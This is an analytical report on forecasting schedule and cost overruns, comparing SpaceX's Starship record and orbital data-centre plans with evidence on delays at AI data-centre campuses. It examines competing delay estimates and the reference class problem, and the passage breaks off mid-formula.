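SpaceX finds many of the faults in its rockets by flying prototypes and accepting that some will explode. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before reaching orbit in 2008. The company then developed the larger Falcon 9, and spent a total of about $390 million developing the two. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing Falcon 9 alone by the agency's traditional methods would have cost nearly $4 billion. SpaceX later learned to land the first stage by practising on customers' launches, where a crash cost the company little because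 the stage had already done its job.

Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, is a harder test of the method. SpaceX flew it 11 times between April 2023 and October 2025. The upper stage reached a controlled splashdown on five flights and was lost on the other six. Three splashdowns in 2024 were followed by three losses in a row in 2025, after SpaceX introduced a new version.

Starship's first flight destroyed the concrete under the launch pad and threw debris over the surrounding area. SpaceX had already begun building a water-cooled steel plate to protect the pad, but it wasn't ready. Musk said the company had wrongly concluded from an engine test on the ground that the concrete would survive one launch. On the seventh flight, vibrations several times stronger than those in ground tests probably caused the propellant leak that led to a fire. In both cases, the ground tests didn't reproduce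 flight conditions closely enough.

Flying prototypes has made SpaceX's rockets cheaper to develop, but it hasn't made its dates reliable.

| Goal | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of Falcon Heavy | 2013 (made in 2011) | February 2018 |
| Starship reaches orbit | Within six months (made in September 2019) | Nearly orbital speed in March 2024 |
| First cargo flight to Mars | 2022 (made in 2017) | Postponed in February 2026 to put the Moon first |
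| Starlink internet service | About 2020 (made in 2015) | Public trial in October 2020 |

NASA also depends on Starship, which it chose in 2021 to land astronauts on the Moon in 2024. GAO reports that NASA now plans the first landing for early 2028, using Starship or a rival lander, whichever is ready. Two major Starship tests, a propellant transfer in orbit and an uncrewed demonstration mission, were already more than a year late.

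The method works best when prototypes are cheap relative to the whole programme and the builder can quickly make another. Outside estimates put the cost of a complete Starship prototype at roughly $100 million, so 11 would cost about a ninth as much as Webb. NASA had only one Webb and could not have used lessons from losing it to improve a second.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to run AI computers on satellites. Some orbits have sunlight almost all the time, and developers wouldn't need land or a grid connection. A data centre in orbit would be new in its technology, scale and site, and no team has built one before.

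Removing heat is one of the main difficulties. There is no air or water to carry it away, so a satellite has to radiate it into space. A flat radiator that emits from both sides gets rid of

P = 2εσAT⁴

watts, where ε is its emissivity (how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1), σ is a physical constant of 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, A is the area of the panel in square metres, and T is its temperature in kelvin. At 27°C, or 300 K, with an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre emits about 830 watts. A gigawatt of heat would need 1.2 square kilometres of radiator, and more in practice because sunlight and heat from the Earth also warm the panels. A radiator 10% hotter in kelvin would emit 46% more, but the chips would have to run hotter too.

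The main cooling system of the International Space Station can remove about 70 kilowatts of heat. That isn't enough for a single standard Nvidia rack, which draws more than 100 kilowatts.

| Developer | Proposal | Date promised |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Two test satellites carrying its AI chips | Early 2027 |
| Starcloud, an American start-up | 5 GW of computing, with solar and cooling panels about 4 km on each side | Most new data centres in space within about ten years of 2025 |
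| SpaceX | Up to a million satellites | Space as the cheapest place for AI computing by 2028 or 2029 |

The hardware that companies had launched by early 2026 was tiny in comparison. In November 2025, Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 and used the chip to train a very small language model. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, less than a millionth of a gigawatt. In May 2025, a Chinese project launched 12 satellites that process data in orbit, the first of a planned 2,800.

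These flights show that ordinary AI chips can work in space for a while, which some people had not expected. Google also exposed its chips to a proton beam on the ground. The memory was the most sensitive part, but it showed irregularities only after almost three times the radiation dose that Google expects over five years. None of these tests covered large radiators, fast links between hundreds of satellites, or replacing broken hardware at scale.

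The cost of orbital data centres depends mainly on the cost of launching them. Google's researchers calculated that they could compete with the energy costs of data centres on the ground if launch prices fell to about $200 a kilogram, which the researchers thought possible by the mid-2030s, at least six years later than Musk's date. Musk has described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year to add 100 GW of computing annually. At 100 tonnes per flight, this would take 10,000 Starship flights a year, whereas SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets about 165 times in 2025.

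Starlink is the best argument for optimism. SpaceX began its trial service about when Musk had said it would, and has since built thousands of similar satellites, improving them as it went. Orbital data centres could benefit from the same repetition if each satellite were small. But SpaceX launched the early Starlink satellites on Falcon 9, a rocket that had been flying for almost a decade. Its plans for orbital computing depend on Starship, which had carried only dummy satellites by October 2025.

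## How late AI data centres have been so far

Much of the record of data centre delays is private. Atif Ansar's figure that nine in ten data centres are late is the nearest thing to a base rate, meaning the usual result for projects of one type. He also told Fierce Network in 2025 that the average delay is 34%. At that rate, a two-year project would take about 32 months.

Ansar co-founded Foresight Works, which sells project-management software to data-centre companies such as Iron Mountain and Compass. Foresight got its data in confidence from private equity firms that finance data centres. Ansar did not say how many projects there were, when companies built them or which estimate was the baseline. He also did not say whether 34% is the average for all projects or only the late ones. If it covers only the late ones and the rest opened on time, the average for all projects is about 31%.

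The missing baseline is the most serious gap. The sample probably also leaves out most of the data centres that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, build with their own money. Still, the figure is plausible, since it is close to the 38% average slip for roads and well below the 65% for nuclear plants. Ansar has a commercial reason to stress delays, since his firm sells a remedy for them. He blames optimistic schedules more than shortages, because planners know in advance that power and equipment can take years to arrive.

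### Forecasts of delay in 2026

Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm, forecast in February that 30% to 50% of the data-centre capacity due in 2026 would not open by December. It tracked 777 projects larger than 50 MW announced since 2024, totalling 190 GW. About 140 of these, totalling 16 GW, were due in 2026. Only 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported that developers might never build some of the late projects.

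Sightline based its forecast partly on 2025, when 26% of 110 projects due that year were late, according to Latitude Media. Sightline's announcement gives 26% as the share of capacity that was late, not the share of projects. These shares can differ a lot because a few large campuses may hold most of the capacity.

Either way, 26% is far below Ansar's nine in ten. One reason is that Sightline seems to count a project as late only if it missed the calendar year it was due, so a data centre due in March that opened in October would not count. This explains only part of the gap, because if two-year projects were due evenly through the year and each slipped by eight months, two-thirds would still open after the year they were due. The figures would be easier to reconcile if most delays were short and a few very long ones raised Ansar's average.

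Sightline's forecast is also hard to reconcile with its own data. If 30% to 50% of the 16 GW is late, 8 to 11 GW would open on time. But only 5 GW was under construction in February, and Sightline gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months. Another 3 to 6 GW would have to come from projects that showed no sign of having started. Either the forecast was too optimistic or Sightline had missed a lot of construction.

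The satellite-analysis company SynMax checked images of each site against permits, company statements and interviews, and concluded that about 40% of the projects were likely to finish more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, which relays the finding from the Financial Times, describes two Texas campuses intended for OpenAI. In Shackelford County, Oracle planned ten buildings with 1.4 GW of capacity for the second half of 2026, but in early April crews had cleared land for six and seemed to be working on only one. In Milam County, only one building of a 1.2 GW campus was under construction.

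OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy replied that the work was on schedule. SynMax thought that one Shackelford building might open by the end of the year, so the companies could be right if their internal plans called for only the first building in 2026. On that estimate, the full 1.4 GW would still not be ready in 2026.

### The Oxford and Marex comparison

*The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) compares the capacity companies delivered with the capacity forecasters expected. The results range from 38% to 70%, but the comparisons have problems.

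| Market | Expected | Delivered | Delivered as share of expected | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, main markets | Over 3,000 MW | 1,749 MW | 58% | Expected figure is capacity under construction |
| Five main European cities | 467 MW | 244 MW | 52% | Delivered figure covers only nine months |
| Europe, CBRE data | 937 MW | 655 MW | 70% | Figures come from different years |
| Asia-Pacific | 4,200 MW | 1,600 MW | 38% | Expected figure is a six-year average |

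The North American result could occur without any delays. Suppose a region always has 3,000 MW under construction and every data centre takes exactly 20 months, as planned. Each year the region will finish 12/20 of that capacity, or 60%, which is almost what Ansar and colleagues found.

The European and Asia-Pacific results suggest that forecasts were too high, but the true shortfalls may be smaller than in the table. The European cities delivered 244 MW in nine months, and at the same pace they would have reached 325 MW, or 70% of the forecast, by the end of the year. The expected figure for Asia-Pacific is based on spreading growth from 32 GW to 57 GW evenly over about six years. If capacity grew by the same percentage each year instead, the first year would add only 3.2 GW, and the 1.6 GW delivered would be half of that.

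The Oxford Smith School's press release, *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), turned this into a claim about AI data centres, but the table covers data centres of all kinds and implies shortfalls of 30% to 62%. Ansar and colleagues also cite Sightline's forecast for 2026, so their paper is not independent support for that forecast. They list Stargate as an outright cancellation because it had scaled back its plans in mid-2025, although it had seven sites operating or under construction when the paper came out.

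### Why the counts disagree

The research firm SemiAnalysis rejected the claim that half of the US data centre capacity planned for 2026 was delayed or cancelled (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*). It explained that the claim spread after Bloomberg used Sightline's data in April to report that developers expected to open 12 GW in 2026 but were building only 5 GW of it. Other outlets then wrote that half of the data centres were delayed or cancelled, although Sightline had found only nine cancellations.

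Knuhtsen and colleagues object that the 5 GW figure is much too low, because satellite images show that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that. They also say that most of the supposedly late capacity comes from announcements that were not credible. For example, Energy Abundance promised a 5 GW campus in Texas with 300 MW open in 2026, but its website had little except a contact button, and satellite images showed no work at the campus site.

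Some databases may also count a real project's capacity before it is due. The developer Cloudburst planned a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, but promised only 50 MW of it for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that included all 1.2 GW in that year. If no capacity opened in 2026, those estimates would show a shortfall of 1.2 GW, although the developer would be only 50 MW behind its own plan.

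The share of expected capacity that opens on time can depend heavily on which capacity counts as expected. In an invented example, developers have announced 20 GW for one year, but only 10 GW of it is under construction. By December, 8 GW has opened, all of it from the projects under construction. That is 80% of the capacity that was under construction but 40% of the capacity announced.

| What counts as expected | Expected | Opened | Share that missed the year |
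|---|---|---|---|
| Everything developers announced | 20 GW | 8 GW | 60% |
| Sites under construction | 10 GW | 8 GW | 20% |
| An analyst's forecast that allows for likely delays | 8 GW | 8 GW | 0% |

Sightline used roughly the first denominator, SynMax roughly the second, and SemiAnalysis the third. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity that North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for data centres that other companies build and rent out had changed by less than 5%.

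A stable forecast shows that little had surprised SemiAnalysis, not that projects opened on time. The firm had already assumed that many projects would miss their promised dates, so a developer could be a year late without changing the forecast. A late site could also cancel out an early one. A stable forecast can also be wrong. SemiAnalysis says it correctly predicted that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. But it wrote this in June, before the outcome was known, so its forecast had only matched CoreWeave's own target.

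SemiAnalysis is right that companies announce far more capacity than they will build. By April 2026 the operator of the main Texas grid was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, almost five times the state's record demand. Ansar and colleagues agree that developers file several requests for one project, and call such capacity "bragawatts". But SynMax's result is harder to dismiss as a product of speculative projects, because its examples had a well-known customer and crews on site. Excluding speculative projects lowers the estimated share of late capacity, but probably not to near 1%.

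All these firms profit from the debate. SynMax sells satellite analysis, and SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to investors and technology companies. Marex, a commodities broker, funded the Oxford research and employs one of the three researchers. Sightline renamed itself Currence in June and launched a paid service that rates whether announced data centres are real. Zou and Taylor's letter announcing the change, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, said that about half of the announced US capacity would never be built. A high estimate helps Currence sell that service, and SemiAnalysis likewise benefits commercially from calling its rivals careless.

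The two sides agree on which developers are most often late. Sightline found the worst delays among smaller and newer companies, and SemiAnalysis says experienced developers allow more time for problems and order equipment earlier. Poorer developers may not be able to afford to order early, because some suppliers of on-site power equipment now want a deposit of 10% to 15% of the price to hold a place in the queue.

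### What had happened by late 2026

The year isn't over, so nobody can yet say how much of the 16 GW opened on time. The evidence since September includes both serious delays and rapid growth.

In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported on an outlook from Currence with the same figures that Sightline had published in February, including the 777 projects and the 5 GW under construction. It was the same estimate under a new name and did not account for the five months of construction since then.

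Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity would open in the next two years, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). This is similar to Sightline's forecast, but both are predictions and depend on what counts as planned capacity.

In October the Financial Times reported that at least 47 large American projects had been late, withdrawn or refused approval during the year, according to 정 (2026), *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. There is no total to compare this count with, so it can't be turned into a rate. In the newspaper's view, AI companies in a hurry had relied on inexperienced developers, which fits what Sightline and SemiAnalysis both found.

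Delays have affected experienced companies too. Telecompaper's *NextDC cuts forecast as Melbourne power delays hit data centre growth* reports that NextDC, an established Australian operator, lowered its forecast of annual operating earnings by more than a third. Power infrastructure for one Melbourne campus was late. NextDC also stopped buying land and starting new developments while it reviewed its spending.

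CoreWeave did better, raising its 2026 revenue forecast in November from $12.4–13.2 billion to $13–13.3 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026). The increase suggests that enough of its data centres opened roughly when it expected. But it is weak support for SemiAnalysis's prediction, because revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly customers start paying.

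Total capacity has grown quickly. The property firm CBRE put capacity in the main North American markets at 6.9 GW at the end of 2024 and about 9.4 GW a year later, a rise of 36%. By mid-2026 it was 10.9 GW (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). If CBRE counted the same markets throughout, companies added about 1.7 GW in 2024, 2.5 GW in 2025 and 1.5 GW in the first half of 2026. These markets are mostly established city regions and leave out many of the newest campuses. Sightline's analyst told Axios that nearly 6 GW had opened worldwide in 2025, a record, and that 2026 was on track to beat it (*Global AI data center boom hits delays*).

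Data centre capacity can grow by a record amount in a year when many projects open late, so total growth doesn't show whether projects are on time. If developers promise 16 GW and open 8 GW, half of the promised capacity is late, even if 8 GW is a third more than they added the year before.

### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, which rents out AI computing power, hired the developer DataOne to build a 300 MW campus in New Jersey. DataOne had never built a data centre in the United States. It planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months by using prefabricated parts, an approach that Knuhtsen and colleagues admire.

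In March 2025, DataOne's chief executive promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. The walls and roof went up quickly, but installing and testing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer. In September an executive said the 50 MW was almost ready. Satellite images showed enough chillers for only half of that capacity, and crews were still installing the rest on 15 December.

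SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50 MW building was complete in January or February 2026, ten to eleven months after the announcement. That is 150% to 175% longer than the four-month plan, and roughly 65% to 85% longer than the September promise, which allowed about six months. At the end of 2025 the campus had about 25 MW of the promised 100 MW.

Ten or eleven months is still fast, since data centres typically take 18 to 36. The slip was so large mainly because the planned build time was so short. A forecaster who ignored DataOne's promise and assumed 18 months would have predicted completion seven or eight months too late.

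### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific was a newer developer of AI data centres when it agreed to provide several for CoreWeave, including one in Denton, Texas. In late 2024 it planned to begin delivery by mid-2025. A few months later it enlarged the Denton project by 70 MW, reported problems with permits and said it would deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. It also had to redesign some of the infrastructure because of changes to Nvidia's new GB200 servers.

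By mid-2025 the company was also blaming weather and construction problems. SemiAnalysis suspects that an exploding transformer contributed. Satellite images from 29 October, two months before the deadline, showed several buildings without chillers. SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss the deadline and warned its clients before CoreWeave's next earnings report.

Outsiders could see the delay in the images, but not its cause. The server redesign is the most relevant cause for other AI campuses, because their developers, unlike those of ordinary warehouses, often have to design the building before the chips are final.

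### Oracle in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, in southern New Mexico, is a campus of about 2.5 GW where Oracle plans to run computers for OpenAI. Its developers talked of investing up to $165 billion. Construction was originally due to start at the end of 2025, with the first operations a year later.

The campus was to make its own electricity from gas, so it needed permits for the power plants and a new pipeline. In the United States, a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year faces a stricter review. The developers applied for permits for two plants, with limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State regulators found that the plants could emit as much as 521 and 388 tons.

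| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Developers apply for the air permits |
| 20 March 2026 | State land office refuses to let the pipeline cross its land |
| 27 April 2026 | Oracle drops the gas turbines and applies to use fuel cells |
| 15 May 2026 | Federal regulators begin a full review of the pipeline |
| 15 July 2026 | State land commissioner refuses the route again |
| 14 August 2026 | Pipeline company moves the opening from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027 |

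The fuel cells would emit much less nitrogen oxide, about 37 tons a year, but they also run on gas. The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) reports that the land commissioner objected to the pipeline's effects on water and the climate. The pipeline company had told federal regulators that it had no workable route around state land.

In September, Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract term that covers events outside a party's control. The notice would let Oracle postpone payments if the campus missed its 2028 target, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026). Oracle said the project was still on schedule. A week earlier, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026) reported that the state's highest court was letting the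 air-permit process resume.

The site still had no power after that ruling. KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reported in October that nobody had started building the power plant. Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that the developers made their first request to postpone the permit process in November. Some buildings were already standing without power.

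Oracle told investors in June that it would begin handing over capacity in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expects no power until 2029. Events since June point more towards SemiAnalysis's forecast. If SemiAnalysis is right, operations will begin more than two years later than originally planned.

None of these problems was a failure of new technology. The developers knew they needed a pipeline and permits, and they signed a contract for gas by August 2026 before the pipeline company had applied for federal approval. SemiAnalysis says local opposition rarely slows a well-funded project that is already under way. Project Jupiter is an exception, and the 2.5 GW affected is about a fifth of all the capacity that Bloomberg's report expected in the United States in 2026.

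### Colossus and the time to one gigawatt

The best-known fast build is the first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI has said it built the data centre and started running 100,000 Nvidia chips there in 122 days in 2024. xAI put the computers in an existing industrial building, so it did not have to wait for a new one. It also brought in its own gas turbines to avoid waiting for a larger grid connection.

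Colossus was fast partly because xAI skipped some of the slowest stages of a normal project. Other developers can do the same only where they can find a suitable empty building and get permission to run turbines. The 122-day figure also comes from xAI, and a company can choose the start date that makes its work look fastest.

For every campus, Epoch AI measures the time from when satellite images or local permits show land clearing or construction to when the site's total power capacity reaches 1 GW, even if the owner plans to build more. Its range of 1 to 3.6 years combines these measurements with projections for unfinished sites.

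The dates are approximate. Clear, detailed images of a site are sporadic, so Epoch AI may first see that a campus has passed 1 GW when it has already reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW. It estimates power partly from the size of the cooling equipment, so its figures can be off by a factor of two in either direction. In the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact.

Forecasts based only on campuses that have already reached 1 GW will be too optimistic, because the fastest sites reach that size first. The projections reduce this problem, but they depend partly on the companies' own schedules.

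The New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene campuses had probably each passed 1 GW by November 2026, including power for cooling and other overheads. The estimates are uncertain enough that one of them could still have been below that level.

Build times also don't show whether a project was late. To measure delays, a forecaster has to record each promised date when a company announces it, before a later announcement replaces it.

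### The Michigan campus and rising costs

Public evidence on cost overruns is much scarcer. The clearest case is a campus Related Digital is building for Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan. The developer put the cost at $7 billion when it announced the project in 2025 and at $16 billion when it secured financing in April 2026, according to *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026). That is a 129% increase, not adjusted for inflation.

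The developer did not explain the increase, so it is unclear whether the scope changed. The second figure might include more power capacity, equipment that the first left out, or interest and other financing costs, which the total for the Vogtle reactors included. If both figures cover the same work, the first estimate was far too low.

Tolomia presents the campus as an example of rising costs throughout the industry. Ordinary price rises can account for only a small part of the difference. In one survey, almost half of respondents said bids had risen 6% to 15% in a year. A 15% rise would bring the original $7 billion to about $8 billion, leaving another $8 billion unexplained. About a fifth reported larger increases, but prices would have had to more than double to explain the whole difference.

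At Epoch AI's typical construction cost of $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $7 billion would pay for a campus of roughly 580 MW and $16 billion for one of roughly 1,330 MW. If the developer always intended to build more than a gigawatt, its first figure was too low or left something out. If it first planned a campus of about half that size, the change of scope could explain most of the increase. Knowing the planned capacity at each date would help most in deciding between these explanations.

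Industry averages have the same problem. The consulting firm Turner & Townsend found that the cost per watt of an ordinary air-cooled data centre rose by 5.5% in its 2025 index. ConstructConnect, which collects construction data, found that the average cost per square foot rose by 80% in a year, from $534 to $960. Over the same period, the average cost of a data centre rose by 60%, from $374 million to $597 million, which implies that the average building became about 11% smaller.

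This is probably because newer buildings hold more computing power in less space, so each square foot needs more wiring and cooling. Forecasters who use cost per square foot would mistake much of the increase caused by this design change for inflation. Cost per watt is a better measure for AI campuses, although it can also rise when owners choose liquid cooling or add their own power plants.

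## Which past projects AI data centres resemble

Forecasters who use the record of reactors, process plants or spacecraft to predict delays at AI campuses are arguing by analogy. In full, the argument runs:

1. AI campuses are first-of-a-kind projects.
2. Earlier first-of-a-kind projects were late because they were new.
3. The opening dates that AI companies announce are comparable to the baselines in the record of those projects.
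4. Therefore AI campuses will be late by similar percentages.

If one of the premises is false, campuses may still be late, but the old record won't show by how much.

### What repeats on a campus and what is new

The best reason to doubt that a campus is first-of-a-kind comes from *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026). The paper defines a "modular native" as a building block designed to be modular from the start, such as a shipping container or a solar cell. Builders combine solar cells into panels, panels into arrays and arrays into farms, following the same rules at each level. In the paper's data, only 2.4% of solar farms overran their budgets by more than 50%, compared with 55% of nuclear plants.

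An AI campus has a similar structure. Racks of servers fill its halls, and each hall has rows of nearly identical cooling units. Ansar told Fierce Network that data centres are alike enough for a builder to work out one schedule carefully and reuse it on later projects.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its statistical significance suggests. Flyvbjerg and colleagues wanted to measure how modular each project type was, but settled for sorting them into two groups. They had also seen the pattern before they tested it. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 2019 *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric dam, had already concluded from their data that fast, modular projects did best. Solar farms also face fewer safety rules than reactors, so modularity may not explain the whole difference.

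Campuses fit the theory imperfectly too. Flyvbjerg and colleagues borrow a definition in which the parts of a module depend strongly on each other and only weakly on other modules. A solar panel can fail without affecting the rest of the farm, but the racks in an AI hall share a cooling loop, and thousands of them may work on the same training run, so their demand for power can rise and fall together.

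The racks also change from one hall to the next, so a builder who repeats a hall design gets only part of the benefit of repetition. *Delay Claims in Data Centre Construction*, by construction lawyers at Fenwick Elliott, says that computing equipment evolves faster than crews can build and commission a large data centre. Owners may then fail to settle the design in time, and crews have to redo work when the cooling or power requirements change. Ansar and colleagues give the example of a hall built in 2023 for air-cooled racks of 30 kilowatts, which by 2026 might have to hold liquid-cooled racks of 100 kilowatts.

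Many planned campuses are also larger than about 1,560 MW, the size above which Sovacool found a higher risk of overrun in energy projects. But unlike a 1,600 MW EPR, which is a single reactor, a campus of that size would consist of about eleven buildings the size of those at Abilene, and the first could open while crews were still working on the last. Size is more of a concern for the power system the buildings share, especially if the campus generates its own electricity.

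The label "first-of-a-kind" therefore suits the power system and the newest cooling equipment. It suits the halls much less well.

### Whether novelty caused the earlier delays

RAND's study is the best evidence that new technology raises costs, but its figures leave out strikes, bad weather and new regulations. Merrow later found no apparent link between new technology and delays. Many delays at AI campuses come from outside the site, and RAND's equations don't account for time spent waiting for a grid connection.

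Ansar and colleagues attribute the delays mainly to grid connections, permits, scarce equipment and a shortage of skilled workers. They mention finished halls that stood idle for months because substation transformers had not arrived. They also say that American projects waited more than four years on average between requesting a grid connection and starting to operate, but the research they cite covers a queue of mostly solar, wind and storage projects. The figure may not apply to data centres, because they connect to the grid to buy power rather than sell it.

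Sightline's results suggest that these outside causes matter more than novelty. Axios reported in February 2026 that developers who had signed contracts early for power and equipment were opening capacity quickly. If new technology were the main cause of delay, those developers should have been late too. But they may also have been the most experienced, which would help them with new technology as well.

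Nearly all the ordinary data centres in Ansar's dataset were late, and most of them presumably used familiar designs. If so, novelty can explain only the part of an AI campus's delay that exceeds the delay expected for an ordinary data centre.

Even the nuclear record supports the second premise less than the AP1000 and the EPR suggest. *Reference Class Forecasting*, by the consulting firm Oxford Global Projects, compared first-of-a-kind reactors with later units in a database of 202 nuclear projects. It found no significant difference in cost overruns, and significantly shorter delays for the first units. But it had cost data on only seven first units and schedule data on only five, and warned that these were too few for reliable estimates.

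The age of the plants may explain the result. Reactors that opened in the 1970s or earlier fell less far behind schedule than those that opened later, so a first unit from that period would compare well with a repeat unit from the 1990s. The comparison shows that crews can finish a familiar design very late, for reasons such as new rules or poor management, but it doesn't show that novelty is harmless.

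Novelty and outside causes of delay also overlap. A 30 MW data centre may fit within an existing substation's spare capacity, while a gigawatt campus usually needs new lines and large transformers. The campus's unusual size therefore causes a longer wait, even though the delay happens at the utility. Size can also provoke opposition. Sightline counted more than ten new proposals for data centre moratoriums in American states in one month.

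Experience should help builders with liquid cooling and on-site power, but it won't shorten a queue that other developers keep joining. A forecaster who attributes all delays to novelty will therefore overestimate how much experience will reduce them.

### Press releases and approved schedules

Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the decision to build. They use only owners' accounts, audits, official reports and academic research, and exclude newspaper articles. Most public dates for AI campuses come from press releases and newspapers, so a researcher following the same rules would have to leave most of them out.

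A company may announce a project before it has a finished design or a confirmed source of power. Ansar and colleagues say that companies may announce large plans partly to intimidate rivals, reassure investors or win government incentives, and that they never fully intended to build some of the announced capacity on the original timetable.

Cost engineers use standard accuracy ranges to describe how much less reliable early estimates are. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ranges from AACE International, an association of cost engineers. Each range should contain the final cost 80% of the time.

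| Purpose of estimate | Share of project definition complete | Final cost could be lower by up to | Final cost could be higher by up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening or feasibility | 0–2% | 30–50% | 30–100% |
| Concept screening | 1–15% | 15–30% | 20–50% |
| Budget approval | 10–40% | 10–20% | 10–30% |

The ranges cover only cost, but an opening date forecast early in a project depends on the same incomplete design. The Hong Kong roads also needed much larger uplifts to their duration estimates at the first stage than at tender.

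A forecaster can correct for part of this by starting from the approved plan. In the earlier invented example of a campus announced for month 24, the board approved a plan in month 9 that allowed another 21 months, which put the opening in month 30. If the project then slips by 34%, like an ordinary data centre, those 21 months become 28 and the campus opens in month 37. That is seven months after the approved date but 13 months after the announced one, a slip of about 55% against the announced schedule.

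The end date also matters, because Flyvbjerg and Budzier stop counting when a project begins to earn revenue. A campus of eight buildings can earn revenue from the first one, perhaps a year before the last is ready, so it could count as on time with seven-eighths of its capacity unfinished. This makes campuses look more punctual, whereas comparing announced dates with the record makes them look later than they are.

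Ansar and colleagues conclude that only 35% to 50% of announced capacity arrives on its original schedule, which would make 50% to 65% of it late. The Oxford Smith School's headline for the same research project instead gives 35% to 50% as the share that is behind schedule.

### The reference class problem

Even with an approved schedule, a clear definition of "open" and reliable records of past projects, a forecaster has to decide which of those projects to use. A 1.2 GW campus in Texas with its own gas turbines and an inexperienced developer is a data centre, a large energy project, a Texan construction site and a first attempt by a new team. Each of these classes has its own record of delays. A class that matched the campus in every respect would have no record to use, because it would contain only the campus.

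Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when the probability of an event changes with how someone classifies it. Many philosophers consider it fatal to frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of similar cases in which an event occurs. Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main rival views, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, have versions of the same problem. If Hájek is right, forecasters can't avoid the problem by relying on their own judgement instead of statistics, because they still have to decide which evidence should shape that judgement.

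The next table applies the average schedule overruns of several project types to a campus with an approved schedule of 24 months. The data centre figure comes from Ansar, and the others come from Flyvbjerg and Budzier.

| Reference class | Share that finished late | Average slip | Forecast for a 24-month plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 22% | 0% | 24 months |
| Transmission lines | 12% | 8% | 26 months |
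| Wind farms | 64% | 22% | 29 months |
| Ordinary data centres | About 90% | 34% | 32 months |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 76% | 36% | 33 months |
| Hydroelectric dams | 80% | 44% | 35 months |
| Nuclear plants | 93% | 65% | 40 months |

The forecasts range from no delay to 16 months of delay. Better data would not remove this range, because the project classes really do differ. Sovacool's separate dataset gives almost the same results for the two extremes. Nuclear plants slipped by 64% on average and solar farms by close to zero, according to Power Magazine. Data centres finish late about as often as nuclear plants, but their average slip is half as large.

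The range is even wider within each row. Oxford Global Projects found an average schedule slip of 61% for pressurised water reactors, the most common type, and 125% for pressurised heavy water reactors, though the second figure comes from only 11 projects. With these slips, a 24-month plan would take 39 or 54 months. The median pressurised water reactor slipped by 40%, which gives 34 months. A forecaster who uses "nuclear plants" as the comparison can therefore report 34, 39 or 54 months without misstating any data.

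Using percentages also means assuming that long and short projects slip in proportion to their length. The average dam in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data opened 27 months late. A campus planned for 24 months would open in month 51 if it slipped by the same number of months, rather than in month 35 if it slipped by the same percentage. Some causes of delay, such as slow work by crews, do grow with the length of a project, but a transformer that arrives a year late delays a two-year project and an eight-year project by the same 12 months. A single late part can therefore cause a large percentage overrun on a short project.

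This freedom lets forecasters choose the answer they want. A developer seeking investors can compare its data centre to solar farms, while an investor betting against the developer can compare it to reactors. The choice can also be biased unintentionally. *The C-BA method* (Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues) lists published criticisms of reference class forecasting, including a case study of an infrastructure project in which experts' biases affected their choice of past projects.

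Oxford Global Projects came close to a related mistake when it suggested that a broad reference class for nuclear costs might exclude American projects, and one for nuclear schedules might exclude Japanese projects, because those countries' results differed so much from the rest. An analyst can reasonably exclude a country because its reactors need a different workforce or licensing process, but excluding it because of its results changes the forecast in a direction the analyst already knows. For example, removing the Japanese reactors, which had the smallest delays, would lengthen the schedule forecast for every other country.

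### Weighting and mixing past projects

One remedy is to use several classes and give more weight to those that resemble the campus most. If class i has an average slip of sᵢ and a weight of wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the forecast slip is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

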